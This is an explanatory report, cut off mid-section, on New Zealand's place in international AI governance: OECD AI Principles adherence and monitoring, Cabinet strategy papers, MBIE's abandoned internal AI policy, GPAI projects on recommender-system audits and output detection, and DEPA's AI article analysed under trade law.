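# New Zealand in international AI governance: the OECD principles, GPAI, DEPA and the AI summits

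## What the OECD AI Principles ask of New Zealand

New Zealand has about five million people, and its firms and public agencies rely on other countries for most of the artificial intelligence they use. The government's policy is to continue this reliance. *New Zealand's Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published by the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE), argues that developing a large general-purpose model often costs hundreds of millions of dollars and requires data that a few technology companies control. It concludes that New Zealand does better to adapt other people's systems to its farms, hospitals and schools than to compete with Google or OpenAI. That reliance leaves New Zealand with little direct say over how developers build and test the technology. Much of its potential influence comes through agreements with other governments, and it takes part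 in four sets of them.

| Date | Event | Legal character |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2019 | The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich democracies, adopts its AI Principles | Soft law |
| 12 June 2020 | New Zealand, Chile and Singapore sign the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA) | Treaty |
| 15 June 2020 | Fifteen founding members launch the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which merged with the OECD's AI work in 2024 | Membership of a body for expert work |
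| November 2023 onwards | Governments hold AI summits at Bletchley Park, then Seoul, Paris and New Delhi | Political declarations |

Soft law consists of principles and declarations that governments agree to and that carry political weight, but that no court or tribunal can enforce. A treaty creates legal obligations between the states that join it. The distinction is less sharp in practice, because a treaty clause may require a party only to try. But it still determines what another government can demand of New Zealand as a legal obligation.

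Several agencies share this work within New Zealand. MBIE leads on AI policy. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade (MFAT) leads on trade agreements and helps coordinate New Zealand's part in international AI initiatives. The Government Chief Digital Officer, within the Department of Internal Affairs, has guided public agencies on using AI, and the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet handles the national security aspects.

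### The Recommendation

The OECD AI Principles, formally the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), were the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The OECD Council, which represents the member governments, can issue a Decision, which legally binds every member that does not abstain, or a Recommendation, which is not legally binding. A Recommendation is a political commitment that governments are expected to "do their best to implement". The OECD calls any government that has made the commitment an adherent, whether or not it is an OECD member.

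As an OECD member, New Zealand became an adherent to the AI Principles when the OECD Council adopted them at ministerial level on 22 May 2019. Parliament did not need to ratify them. Non-members can adhere separately, and eight had done so by the end of 2023. In the 2025 strategy, MBIE called New Zealand a "signatory" to principles "agreed by 42 countries". Both descriptions are imprecise, because governments do not sign OECD Recommendations and the principles had 46 adherents by December 2023.

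The first half of the text concerns "AI actors", meaning the organisations and people who play an active part in the life of an AI system, from design to retirement. Adherents undertake to promote and implement five values-based principles:

- **Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being.** AI should benefit people and the planet, reduce inequalities and help protect natural environments.
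- **Rule of law, human rights and democratic values.** AI actors should respect these, including fairness, privacy and labour rights, and keep humans able to oversee the systems.
- **Transparency and explainability.** People should know when they are dealing with AI, and those whom an output harms should have the information to challenge it.
- **Robustness, security and safety.** Systems should work without unreasonable risk throughout their lives, and people should be able to override, repair or retire them.
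- **Accountability.** AI actors should answer for their systems, keep data and decisions traceable, and manage risk at every phase.

The second half contains five recommendations to governments themselves:

- **Research and development.** Consider long-term public investment, including in open datasets, and encourage private investment.
- **An AI ecosystem.** Foster access to data, computing power, connectivity and know-how.
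- **Governance and policy.** Allow controlled testing, review and adapt the rules, and work with other jurisdictions so that different regimes fit together.
- **Skills and jobs.** Equip people to use AI and secure a fair transition for workers, including through dialogue with them.
- **International co-operation.** Share knowledge, promote global technical standards and collect comparable indicators.

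The OECD AI Principles are weakly worded, even for soft law. Governments "should consider" investing, and they should "review and adapt, as appropriate, their policy and regulatory frameworks" as these apply to AI. The second provision, from the recommendation on governance, matters most for New Zealand. Nothing in the text calls for an AI statute. The preamble recognises that existing law on privacy, consumer protection and human rights already bears on AI, while noting that some of it may need assessment and that governments may need new approaches. A government can therefore adhere to the Principles without passing an AI act, but it is harder to see how it could do so without looking for gaps in its existing law.

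The Council has revised the text twice. In November 2023 it changed the definition of an AI system to make clear that a system's objectives may be implicit, that the Recommendation covers generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content), and that some systems keep changing after deployment. Law-makers elsewhere then made the new wording binding by including it in instruments such as the European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI, but New Zealand has not done so.

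The Council made more substantive changes in May 2024. It added references to misinformation, misuse of systems outside their intended purpose, and environmental sustainability. It spelled out what people should learn about the systems that affect them, and moved traceability and risk management under accountability so that they apply across all the principles. It also added the language on overriding and decommissioning systems that cause undue harm. In its report on the first five years of the Recommendation, the OECD (2024) linked that language to the debate about humans losing control of AI, a main topic at the Bletchley Park summit six months earlier.

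### How the OECD follows progress

The OECD Council has told its Digital Policy Committee to report on how adherents are implementing the Recommendation, but no one inspects New Zealand's compliance. The committee works through the Working Party on AI Governance, a group of national delegates. Its first report came in April 2024. The next is due by May 2029, within five years of the Recommendation's revision, and after that the committee has to report only once every ten years.

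Between reports, the OECD relies on a twice-yearly survey, inviting a contact point in each of some 70 jurisdictions to enter new policies into a structured questionnaire with fields for budgets, instruments and target groups. The answers go into a public database on the OECD.AI Policy Observatory, its online hub for AI policy. By January 2024 the database held 1,020 initiatives, of which the European Union and the 46 adherents had reported 850. The OECD took this volume as a sign of the adherents' commitment. That seems generous, because governments choose what to enter, and the total doesn't show which initiatives are working programmes and which have only been announced. The 2024 report also assesses the adherents collectively, finding for one principle after another that "evidence indicates progress by Adherents".

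On 19 February 2026 the OECD (2026) released the technical paper for the OECD.AI Index, which it designed to track how far governments have carried out the Recommendation. The index compares OECD member countries using 28 indicators, grouped under the five recommendations to governments. It is not structured around the values-based principles, so a government could do well by funding research and training even if its agencies did not explain their AI systems to the people affected.

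New Zealand scores poorly on the OECD's Digital Government Index, which measures the foundations of digital government rather than AI itself. In the 2025 edition it scored 0.48, slightly lower than in 2023, against an average of 0.70, and it was below average on all six dimensions. The companion index of open government data is more relevant to the Recommendation, under which governments should consider investing in open datasets. New Zealand scored 0.29 on that index, against an average of 0.53, and 0.11 on government support for the re-use of data, against an average of 0.40. Both sets of figures cover 2023 and 2024, before New Zealand had an AI strategy.

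The OECD also offers governments an optional AI Policy Toolkit. According to Digital Watch's *OECD launches AI Policy Toolkit for governments*, officials can use it to find policy examples from other countries and adapt them, and it is deliberately non-prescriptive. In *Evolving with innovation*, the OECD argues that non-binding principles let each country fit them to its own conditions at a pace it can manage, though this also means a country can choose to move slowly.

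### The principles in Cabinet

In June 2024 Judith Collins, then Minister of Science, Innovation and Technology, asked her colleagues to decide how New Zealand would deal with AI. Her paper, *Approach to work on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is the origin of what the government calls its light-touch approach. Collins proposed that ministers consider new regulation only "to unlock innovation or address acute risks", and that they then favour changes to existing law, voluntary guidance, industry codes and technical standards over a standalone AI act. She argued that existing privacy, consumer protection and human rights laws were largely technology-neutral, and that rules aimed at "speculated harms" could be too broad and damage productivity.

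Collins gave the OECD AI Principles a prominent place, and Cabinet agreed to promote them as "a key direction" of New Zealand's approach, reasoning that they were shared with trusted partners and would serve as a visible signal. The Cabinet paper recorded no immediate financial or legislative implications. An appendix described the principles as soft law, which nobody enforces but adherents are strongly expected to implement. This form broadly allowed Cabinet to endorse a set of international commitments without having to spend or legislate.

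Collins had asked MBIE for guidance for firms and a "roadmap" to raise uptake in the private sector, and she wanted a work programme across portfolios by September 2024, but she did not propose a national strategy. In January 2024, 41 of the 46 adherents to the OECD principles already had a strategy, and three more were writing one. By mid-2025 New Zealand was the only OECD member without one.

Neither Collins's paper nor the one that followed it explicitly explains the delay. The most likely reason is that ministers did not think they needed a strategy. They wanted businesses to take up AI, believed businesses were best placed to work out how, and preferred to leave coordination to the agencies, so they would have seen little value in a central plan.

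International rankings helped to change ministers' minds about an AI strategy. In June 2025 Shane Reti, who had taken over the science portfolio, took the paper *Going for Growth* (Office of the Minister of Science, Innovation and Technology, 2025) to Cabinet with a draft strategy attached. He reported that New Zealand ranked 40th of 188 countries in the Government AI Readiness Index, produced by the consultancy Oxford Insights, and 35th of 36 in Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy indicator. He argued that such results made it harder to attract talent and investment, and that many of the indices took account of whether a country had a strategy. He added that a strategy could raise New Zealand's credibility as a place for digital innovation and as a partner in global forums on AI governance.

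Part of this reasoning is circular. If an index gives marks for having a strategy, publishing one improves the score even if nothing else changes. Reti said fairly openly that the government needed a public position "for the purposes of overseas rankings", and he called MBIE's forthcoming guidance for business "as practically important as the strategy is symbolically important". The point about credibility is plausible, since a government with no stated policy has little to put forward in a negotiation. But Reti named no forum in which the lack of a strategy had disadvantaged New Zealand.

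MBIE published the strategy in July 2025. Reti wrote in his foreword that it "confirms New Zealand's adoption of the OECD's AI Principles", which changed nothing in law or politics, since New Zealand had been an adherent for six years. MBIE's later statement that adopting the principles "does not require additional regulatory overlay beyond existing law" is more consequential. MBIE reads the obligation correctly, but the OECD, in its commentary on the 2024 revision, emphasises that putting the principles into practice "often involves adapting existing legal frameworks or creating new regulations".

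The strategy also draws much more on the Recommendation's advice to governments than on its values-based principles. Reti told Cabinet that he had framed the strategy around five "main principles", and he listed the five recommendations to governments: policy environment, skills, ecosystem, international co-operation and research. The values-based principles appear beside them in a table, and reach firms mainly through the voluntary guidance that MBIE issued with the strategy.

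Many of the measures under the five headings were already under way, including a 15% tax credit for research and development, a research fund with AI among its six priorities, and a $12 million programme with Singapore on AI for healthy ageing. Reti's paper included no new funding for the strategy itself. Later support has continued to focus on uptake. Interest.co.nz's *Small business AI grants scheme extended to mid-2027* reports that the government extended a pilot of $15,000 AI grants for small businesses by six months.

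In the strategy paper, Cabinet agreed to keep New Zealand's rules "no more restrictive than comparator countries in the OECD". This commitment treats those countries' rules as an upper limit on regulation, whereas the OECD Recommendation sets a minimum standard of good conduct.

### MBIE's own AI policy

A government can adhere to principles for years without outsiders being able to tell whether they change how its officials act. An episode inside MBIE gives a rare view of how officials act in practice, and it is revealing because MBIE leads AI policy and wrote the strategy.

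The reporter Phil Pennington obtained the ministry's papers under the Official Information Act after waiting more than 100 working days, and published his story, *MBIE abandons AI policy in same month AI expansion recommended*, on 4 December 2026. Pennington (2026) reports that a new internal AI Council told the ministry around May 2025 to write a policy on the responsible use of AI. A working group from six units, including legal, ethics and privacy, drafted one. Consultation from December to late January drew almost 90 submissions from staff and their union. They raised concerns about risk assessment, approvals and training, and about the lack of attention to Māori data sovereignty (the claim of Māori to govern data about themselves) and to Te Tiriti o Waitangi, the 1840 treaty between Māori and the Crown.

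In March 2026 the ministry dropped the work without telling the staff it had consulted. It explained, and repeated to Pennington in December, that it wanted to "normalise" the use of AI and manage it through its existing oversight of technology. The Public Service Association, the union, said it had "heard nothing since" January.

That same month seven people at MBIE tried out Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant, for drafting ministers' replies to letters. The assessment found efficiency gains under human review. It also found that Copilot's output included made-up information, and that most staff reviewing the drafts accepted the first one or made only minor edits. One of about a dozen recommendations was to extend AI "across all common processes" within two years. The recommendations came from a joint study with Victoria University of Wellington. MBIE told Pennington that they were not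 its own, and did not say whether it had accepted them. It has since begun early tests of AI agents, which act with more autonomy, on ministerial correspondence.

It is not clear that MBIE departed from the OECD AI Principles. The accountability principle concerns systematic risk management at each phase of a system's life, which an organisation can do through its ordinary technology controls as well as through a specific AI policy. The Government Chief Digital Officer's guidance on responsible AI also covers the public service. MBIE looks weakest on the recommendation about work, under which governments should cooperate closely with stakeholders on the responsible use of AI in the workplace. MBIE asked staff for their views and then shelved the project without saying anything, which is a poor example of such cooperation.

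The OECD text would have been little help to the staff on Te Tiriti. It has a line on including underrepresented populations but does not mention indigenous peoples, so the Crown's obligations to Māori come from New Zealand's constitutional history. Collins had acknowledged in 2024 that the Crown "may have" such obligations arising from AI.

This was one ministry's decision, and the papers Pennington describes do not show that it harmed anyone. But it suggests that adherence to the principles has little influence inside an agency. MBIE did not mention the principles when it explained the decision. The OECD's monitoring is also unlikely to detect a case like this, because a survey in which governments list their initiatives is a poor way to find the ones they abandon.

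### Whether existing law is enough

MBIE dropped its policy on the grounds that existing oversight was enough, and the government makes the same argument against an AI act. Critics reply that principles do little without a law and someone to enforce it. New Zealand AI experts pressed for regulation in an open letter in 2025. In September 2026, *New Zealand academics call for AI office as fears grow* (Mitchell, 2026) reported similar views from Andrew Lensen, a senior lecturer in artificial intelligence, and other researchers in computing and law. They wanted domestic oversight and clearer regulation, and pointed to existing harms such as deepfakes and discrimination.

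The argument also came up in the 2026 election campaign. In *Making AI work for NZ* (2026), the New Zealand Labour Party objected that the light-touch approach "leaves too many decisions to the Big Tech companies" and promised clear standards for decisions that affect people's lives.

The government replies that existing law still applies when firms use AI, since a firm that misuses personal data or misleads customers with AI breaks the same statutes as one that does so without it. This is true, and critics who call AI unregulated in New Zealand overstate their case. The government also argues that uncertainty about future rules deters investment, so promising stable and permissive policy is itself a way to raise uptake.

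The evidence for this second part is weaker than ministers suggest. In the 2024 paper, the Office of the Minister of Science, Innovation and Technology cited a 2021 survey in which only 28% of businesses felt they understood the legal and ethical implications of AI well, and another in which 78% of New Zealand's small-business respondents worried that AI was outpacing regulation. Firms' uncertainty is a reason for clearer rules or guidance, but not much reason to think they fear an AI act. If anything, the second survey suggests that small businesses worry about too little regulation.

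The Privacy Commissioner, who oversees one of the statutes the government relies on, has taken a position between the two camps, and I think it is the strongest of the three.

In 2024 he agreed that New Zealand did not yet need an AI-specific law, but warned that work on how existing law applies was too slow. A year later he still saw no need for such a law, but wrote of "known regulatory gaps" that put New Zealand behind its peers and proposed updating the Privacy Act as an achievable first step. The Office of the Minister of Science, Innovation and Technology printed his comment in the 2025 paper. He cited a survey across 47 nations in which four out of five New Zealanders did not consider the current regulation of AI adequate, and wrote that he had yet to see any analysis of where existing rules work well and where they leave gaps. The Recommendation calls for this kind of analysis when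 it asks governments to review and adapt their rules, and New Zealand has been politically, though not legally, committed to it since 2019.

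## New Zealand in the Global Partnership on AI

The OECD Recommendation describes trustworthy AI but gives governments few tools for checking whether a particular system fits the description. GPAI's fifteen founders, including New Zealand, wanted to close that gap by having researchers from many countries work on practical projects. New Zealand academics led one of the more ambitious projects.

### A late founder

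New Zealand was a founding member of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which other governments had spent two years designing. The idea came from Canada and France, whose leaders, Justin Trudeau and Emmanuel Macron, announced an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence just before the 2018 G7 summit. Canadian and French ministers presented its mandate that December. According to FCC Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*, G7 leaders were referring to it as GPAI by the Biarritz summit of August 2019. It began in May 2020 with only the G7 countries. Startup Daily reported at the launch that Australia, New Zealand, India and several others had joined in the previous fortnight.

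The other founders at the launch on 15 June 2020 were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, South Korea, Singapore, Slovenia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The founders promised in their *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) to support AI that respects human rights and democratic values "as elaborated in the OECD Recommendation on AI". New Zealand had accepted that text a year earlier, so joining GPAI added no new principles, and it added no legal duties because the statement is a declaration of intent.

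It is unclear why New Zealand joined, or which minister or ministry made the decision. Other founders' decisions are better documented. The Government of Canada (2020) led its announcement with its innovation minister, Navdeep Bains. In *Australia joins global partnership on artifical intelligence*, published by Australia's Department of Industry, the minister, Karen Andrews, said that membership gave Australia a seat at the table. No comparable New Zealand statement has come to light.

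New Zealand probably wanted much the same as Australia did. It had also recently worked with France. In 2019 a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch and streamed the attack on Facebook. New Zealand and France responded by launching the Christchurch Call, a set of voluntary commitments by governments and technology companies to eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online. New Zealand's main contribution to GPAI grew out of the same concern.

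### How experts produced a report

In GPAI's original form, ministers from the member countries sat on a council, and an executive council prepared decisions for them. Four working groups did the research, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. A centre of expertise in Montréal supported the first two groups and one in Paris supported the others, while a secretariat at the OECD served the governing bodies. Members nominated experts to the working groups, and these experts developed projects with help from the centres' staff.

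*Responsible AI for Social Media Governance* (Knott, Hannah and colleagues, 2021), a paper from GPAI's social media project, proposed a way to measure how platforms' algorithms affect users. Six of its eleven authors worked at the universities of Otago and Auckland. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley, was on the wider project team, and staff from the Montréal centre, CEIMIA, provided support.

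The funding came from several sources. Canada funds CEIMIA, as France funds the Paris centre. The University of Otago paid for the legal review that accompanied the report, and the authors' employers presumably paid for much of their time. There is no sign of a dedicated New Zealand government grant.

The report was not binding either. It opens with a notice that it gives the personal opinions of GPAI experts, which GPAI, the OECD and their members do not necessarily share. New Zealand could have ignored it without breaking any commitment, although in this case its officials helped.

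Alistair Knott, the lead author, is the New Zealander with the clearest record in GPAI. The OECD's *Alistair Knott* describes him as an AI researcher with 30 years' experience, now at Victoria University of Wellington, who co-leads the social media project and has also worked on algorithms for the Christchurch Call. Apart from his collaborators, other New Zealanders' involvement is poorly documented. The OECD's *Emma Naji* applies a GPAI label to Naji, an adviser at Stats NZ who used to run the AI Forum, an industry and research body, but the label does not show who nominated Naji or what work followed. There seems to be no full public list of New Zealand's nominees.

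### Testing what recommender systems do

A recommender system selects and orders the posts, videos or accounts in someone's feed. It learns from what the person clicks on, which depends partly on what the system has already shown them. Knott and colleagues review theoretical models in which this loop pushes users into narrow pockets of content, the "filter bubble" effect.

Researchers disagree about whether this happens on real platforms. Those outside the companies have logged volunteers' browsing, analysed data that companies release, and used automated accounts to follow a system's suggestions. Some found significant harm, while others found small effects or none. Knott and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the methods, none of which properly tests cause and effect. For example, someone who watches extremist videos may have gone looking for them rather than been led to them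 by the system.

The companies already run the right kind of experiment. To improve a recommender, they give different versions to different groups of users and compare how the groups behave, usually to find out which version keeps people more engaged. Knott and colleagues proposed that a government ask a company to add another measurement to these trials:

1. The company tests versions of its recommender on separate groups, as it would anyway.
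2. It measures each group's relationship with harmful content as well as its engagement.
3. It shares the differences between the groups, while keeping its code and its users' personal data private.

For the first study they chose terrorist and violent extremist content, because companies already share a database of it through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body. Some of their suggested measures concern contact with the material, and others concern movement towards it. For harmful content more broadly, they argued that each country's communities should write the definitions, with the most say going to those harmed most. They tried this in consultations in New Zealand.

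The design is good because comparing groups within a trial can isolate the algorithm's effect, which outside observation cannot do. But comparing two versions shows only which is worse, not how much harm is common to both. Extremist content is also rare, so a country of five million may not supply enough cases for a clear answer. The trial depends, too, on a company agreeing to look for evidence that its own product is harmful.

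Getting that agreement took much of the following year. By November 2021 the New Zealand government had invited one company, which the report does not name, to take part. CEIMIA's *Governance and Human Rights* lists discussions with Twitter, YouTube and Facebook, and with the governments of New Zealand, Britain, Canada and France. Two officials from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, David Reid and Paul Ash, helped approach companies, and GPAI's *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms* (2022) lists them as invited specialists. The project's most concrete success was a pilot of this kind with Twitter and Microsoft, which, according to the same report, the New Zealand and United States governments had announced at a Christchurch Call summit.

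That was an agreement to run a pilot, and no published result seems to answer the original question of whether a recommender draws New Zealanders towards extremist material. The team continued its work and in 2023 produced a report on crowdsourcing the examples used to train classifiers, the programs that platforms use to spot harmful content.

### A detector as the price of release

Also in 2023, Knott and several members of the project argued in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* that a company should not be allowed to release a generative AI model to the public until it could demonstrate a reliable way of detecting the model's output. They said the company should then give the public a tool for checking whether the model had produced a given piece of content.

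The argument for putting this duty on developers is practical. A developer can build a hidden statistical pattern, or watermark, into a model's output, or keep a searchable record of that output. A teacher or newspaper editor can do neither and has to guess from the style. The main difficulty is that people can paraphrase a text until the watermark disappears. Models with downloadable weights are harder still, because users can run them on their own machines and remove the safeguard.

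The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, similarly requires providers of generative systems to mark their output in a machine-readable way so that it can be detected as artificial. But the Act does not make a public detection tool a condition of release, and people were already widely discussing watermarking while European lawmakers were drafting it. The similarity alone is therefore not enough to credit Knott's group with the provision. New Zealand has no AI act and no equivalent requirement.

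### The merger with the OECD

The OECD hosted GPAI's secretariat under an agreement with Canada and France that was due to expire in December 2023, and negotiations on a replacement failed. Members extended the arrangement by six months while a smaller group, initially of 18, discussed what to do. The group offered a choice between moving the secretariat out of the OECD and combining GPAI with the OECD's own work on AI. In March 2024, the executive council chose to combine them.

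The executive council approved GPAI's (2024) concept note for the merger on 26 June and asked ministers to approve it in writing by 28 June, with silence counting as consent. GPAI announced the merger in New Delhi the following week.

The new body kept the GPAI name and brought in every OECD country. It started with 44 countries (OECD, 2024). A plenary of all members now meets at least twice a year and decides by consensus on the budget, the work programme and new members. Ministers meet as a council to give general direction. A steering group prepares business between plenaries but cannot make decisions.

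The merger combined GPAI's experts with the OECD's separate expert network. In their New Delhi declaration, members of GPAI (2024) committed to a single expert community, which now has more than 500 people. Governments can nominate experts at any time, and the secretariat can invite others. More importantly, an expert report now needs the plenary's approval before it can carry the GPAI name. This gives a published report more official weight than Knott's had in 2021, but it also means that a single government can hold up a report it objects to, such as one about its own technology companies.

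Being a founding member now gives New Zealand no formal advantage. The concept note rules out any "distinctions or disparities" between members, and OECD countries that had not joined GPAI before 2024 came in with the same rights, so New Zealand would be a member today even if it had not joined in 2020. It also had no place in the interim steering group for the rest of 2024, which was drawn from 15 other countries and the European Union.

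Membership has since grown to 46 countries and the European Union, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. New entrants pay €20,000 a year, which would be a small sum for New Zealand, though the OECD gives no figure there for founders' contributions.

### What New Zealand has done with its membership

New Zealand's ministers seem to have given GPAI little attention even before the merger. In July 2023, three years after New Zealand helped to found GPAI, Cabinet decided that the country should "strengthen its understanding of relevant multilateral fora" on AI (MBIE, *Additional Item*, Cabinet minute, 2023).

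The June 2024 Cabinet paper that set out the light-touch approach doesn't mention GPAI either. In it, the Office of the Minister of Science, Innovation and Technology warned that international AI initiatives were multiplying, said New Zealand needed to reconsider which ones served its interests, and proposed that MFAT lead the advice. The Cabinet committee's decision is dated 26 June, the day GPAI's executive council approved the merger.

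A year later, in a draft of the national strategy, MBIE singled out United Nations resolutions, the AI summits and the Asia-Pacific forum APEC, but not GPAI. The published chapter, MBIE's *International collaboration and investment*, says New Zealand will engage in "the most important global fora on AI governance" and names only one network of governments, Digital Nations, whose 2027 meeting New Zealand will chair.

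There is little on record about New Zealand's part in GPAI in 2025 and 2026. GPAI's council met in New Delhi in February 2026, alongside the AI summit there. Shane Reti announced that he would go to the summit (Scoop, *Minister To Attend AI Impact Summit In India*), but it is not clear whether he also attended the council. No New Zealand-led project in the merged body has come to light. Outside GPAI, officials asked ministers to agree to attend a Washington meeting of Pax Silica, an American-led group concerned with AI supply chains, and to endorse a joint statement on AI (MFAT, *New Zealand invited to attend Pax Silica Summit as an observer*, 2026).

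Ministers may have had good reason to look elsewhere. Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024) concludes that GPAI struggled to find a suitable structure, a stable budget and a clear mission, and that joining the OECD would fix these problems. Its author, Andrew Wyckoff, formerly ran the OECD's science and technology directorate, which is a reason to discount his optimism about the merger somewhat. But his account of GPAI's problems fits the facts, since GPAI relied on a few governments to fund its centres and its hosting agreement lapsed with no successor ready.

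The defence is that GPAI gives a small country expertise it could not fund alone. Australia's Department of Industry gave this as a reason for supporting the merger, hoping to learn from GPAI's and the OECD's experts. Knott's project is the best New Zealand evidence for it. Through GPAI, researchers in Dunedin and Auckland worked with colleagues in Pisa, Oxford and Berkeley, supported by Canadian-funded staff, on a problem that mattered a great deal in New Zealand. GPAI contributed a research team and a well-designed question, but the Christchurch Call probably did more to get the companies to take part, since they had already made commitments under it.

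On balance, the defence holds better for New Zealand's researchers than for its government. Officials in the Prime Minister's department used the project because they were already working on online extremism. There is little sign that anyone elsewhere in government used GPAI's work, and the merger hasn't obviously changed that. New Zealand can still nominate experts and propose projects at little cost, but for the government to use their work, a ministry would need to have a question it wanted them to answer.

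## The artificial intelligence article in the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement

DEPA is the only treaty among New Zealand's four channels, so it is the most likely source of any AI obligation that another government could legally hold New Zealand to. New Zealand, Chile and Singapore signed it on 12 June 2020. It is a digital trade agreement with rules on electronic invoices, customs forms, privacy and online consumer protection, and one article on AI.

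### Why three small countries wrote it

Singapore proposed the DEPA talks, which began in May 2019 alongside a meeting of Asia-Pacific trade ministers in Chile, according to a chronology by the Japanese research institute RIETI. Ministers announced in January 2020 that they had agreed on the substance, and MFAT put a draft online while lawyers checked it.

The treaty could take effect once two of the three signatories had completed their legal procedures, and it took effect on 7 January 2021. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, gives that date for all three countries, but Chile appears to have completed its procedures later that year.

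MFAT set out New Zealand's reasons for the agreement in its *Digital Economy Partnership Agreement National Interest Analysis* (2020). Digital trade had outgrown the global rules, and the World Trade Organization moves slowly because so many members have to agree. New Zealand's digital exporters are small, so differences between countries' rules cost them relatively more. A small country can't impose its own rules on others, but it can write model rules early and hope larger countries adopt them. MFAT called this "policy entrepreneurship" and said it often secured New Zealand a place in negotiations.

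DEPA has sixteen modules, most of them on a single theme such as data or digital identity. A government can copy a module into an agreement of its own, but DEPA's accession article does not provide for joining only some modules.

MFAT expected little immediate effect. It did no economic modelling, reasoning that the treaty was mostly about cooperation, and found that New Zealand could comply without changing any law or regulation.

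### The four paragraphs on AI

The AI article is Article 8.2 of the signed text, which the Singapore Ministry of Trade and Industry published as *Digital Economy Partnership Agreement*. The article has four short paragraphs.

In the article's first paragraph, the parties recognise that the use of AI has become increasingly widespread. In the second, they recognise the importance of "ethical and governance frameworks" for trusted, safe and responsible use. They also acknowledge the benefits of "ultimately ensuring that such frameworks are internationally aligned", so that people can adopt and use AI more easily across the member countries. This is a trade argument, since a company that sells the same software in Santiago and Singapore would rather not satisfy two sets of rules. Neither paragraph creates a duty, because the parties recognise these points without promising to act on them.

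The duties are in the third and fourth paragraphs. The parties "shall endeavour to promote the adoption" of these frameworks. When they adopt them, they "shall endeavour to take into consideration" internationally recognised principles or guidelines. The article gives four examples, probably derived from the OECD AI Principles: transparency, explainability, fairness and human-centred values. The second duty is very weak because a government only has to try to consider the principles, and doesn't have to actually consider or follow them.

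Article 8.2 doesn't define AI, set a deadline or require a regulator. It also doesn't require a framework to be law, so the voluntary guidance that MBIE issued for businesses in 2025 would count. DEPA also excludes services supplied under governmental authority and information that a government holds, and it mostly excludes government procurement. The article therefore barely applies to how ministries use AI. MBIE's trial of Copilot for ministers' letters, for example, would probably fall outside it.

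### What "shall endeavour" requires

"Shall endeavour" usually marks a best-endeavours clause, which legally obliges a party to try to do something but not to achieve it. New Zealand would have to make a genuine effort, and would probably be in breach if it did nothing or worked against the adoption of such frameworks. Within those limits, it has wide discretion over what to do and how fast.

DEPA's dispute settlement covers Article 8.2, the AI article, which isn't among the four articles exempted by an annex. If Singapore thought New Zealand was not making the effort the article requires, it could request consultations and, after 60 days without a resolution, a tribunal of three arbitrators. The tribunal would normally issue an initial report within 150 days of the last arbitrator's appointment. A losing government has to fix the breach "whenever possible". If it doesn't, and the two sides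 can't agree on compensation, the winner may suspend treaty benefits of equivalent effect.

Such a case seems very unlikely. New Zealand could point to its AI strategy and guidance as evidence of effort. Even if New Zealand lost, the arbitrators would struggle to value the trade that Singapore had lost because New Zealand did too little to promote a framework. No DEPA dispute over AI has come to light.

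### Data, sandboxes and exceptions

AI systems need data, and several of DEPA's other provisions affect how companies can obtain and move it.

| Provision | What New Zealand has to do | Does dispute settlement apply? |
|---|---|---|
| AI (8.2) | Try to promote governance frameworks and consider recognised principles | Yes |
| Personal information (4.2) | Have a legal framework that protects it | Yes |
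| Cross-border data transfers (4.3) | Nothing new | No |
| Location of computing facilities (4.4) | Nothing new | No |
| Data innovation (9.4) | Try to collaborate on data-sharing projects and sandboxes | Yes |
| Publication of laws (13.2) | Publish relevant laws promptly | Yes |

The privacy article is the most binding of those that bear directly on AI, although New Zealand already complied through its Privacy Act. The data innovation article could be useful to a small country. It covers data sandboxes, which are controlled settings where businesses share data, including personal information, to try out new uses. New Zealand companies often have too little local data to train a specialised model, and joint projects with Singapore or Chile might supply more. But this article, too, only requires the parties to try to work together on such projects.

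Under a second annex to DEPA, the articles on data transfers and computing facilities create no rights or obligations under the treaty, although they read like its strictest rules. The parties only "affirm their level of commitments" on these subjects. As worded, the articles require governments to let businesses send data abroad and forbid them to make a company keep its servers in the country as a condition of operating there. The wording repeats that of the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), a much larger trade agreement that also includes Japan, Canada and Australia. MFAT explained that the articles set a standard for newcomers, who have to be ready to commit to something similar.

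DEPA also has broad exceptions. A government may take measures that it considers necessary for its essential security. It may also take measures needed to protect public morals, health or privacy, provided that it doesn't use them as disguised protectionism. A separate exception for Te Tiriti o Waitangi lets New Zealand give Māori more favourable treatment where it considers this necessary, subject to a similar condition. Arbitrators may not interpret Te Tiriti, only decide whether a measure is inconsistent with another party's rights under DEPA.

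### A law on hiring algorithms

Some of the people MFAT consulted about DEPA objected that digital rules have wide social effects and don't belong in trade agreements. To test that objection, suppose Parliament requires companies to disclose how a hiring algorithm reaches its decisions, and an Auckland employer ranks its applicants with software from a Sydney firm.

DEPA would hardly affect the law. The agreement has no rule on source code, the instructions programmers write to make software. The law would also promote explainability and transparency, two of the four principles that Article 8.2 names. The article acknowledges the benefits of alignment but does not require it, so another party would have little basis for complaining that New Zealand's rule differed from its own. DEPA would require New Zealand to publish the law promptly and, where possible, to publish the proposal in advance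 and let the other parties comment.

The CPTPP has a source-code rule, Article 14.17. It bars a government from requiring access to the source code of software owned by a person or company from another member country, as a condition of importing, distributing, selling or using that software. The rule covers mass-market software and exempts software for critical infrastructure. Its effect on the hiring law depends on what companies would have to disclose:

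- **An explanation to applicants.** If the employer has to tell people which factors counted and how heavily, the law is probably safe, because an explanation is not source code. Some later agreements, such as the one between the United States, Mexico and Canada, also protect algorithms, but the CPTPP rule does not mention them.
- **Source code before sale.** If the Sydney firm has to give a regulator its code before it can sell the product, the law conflicts with the rule.
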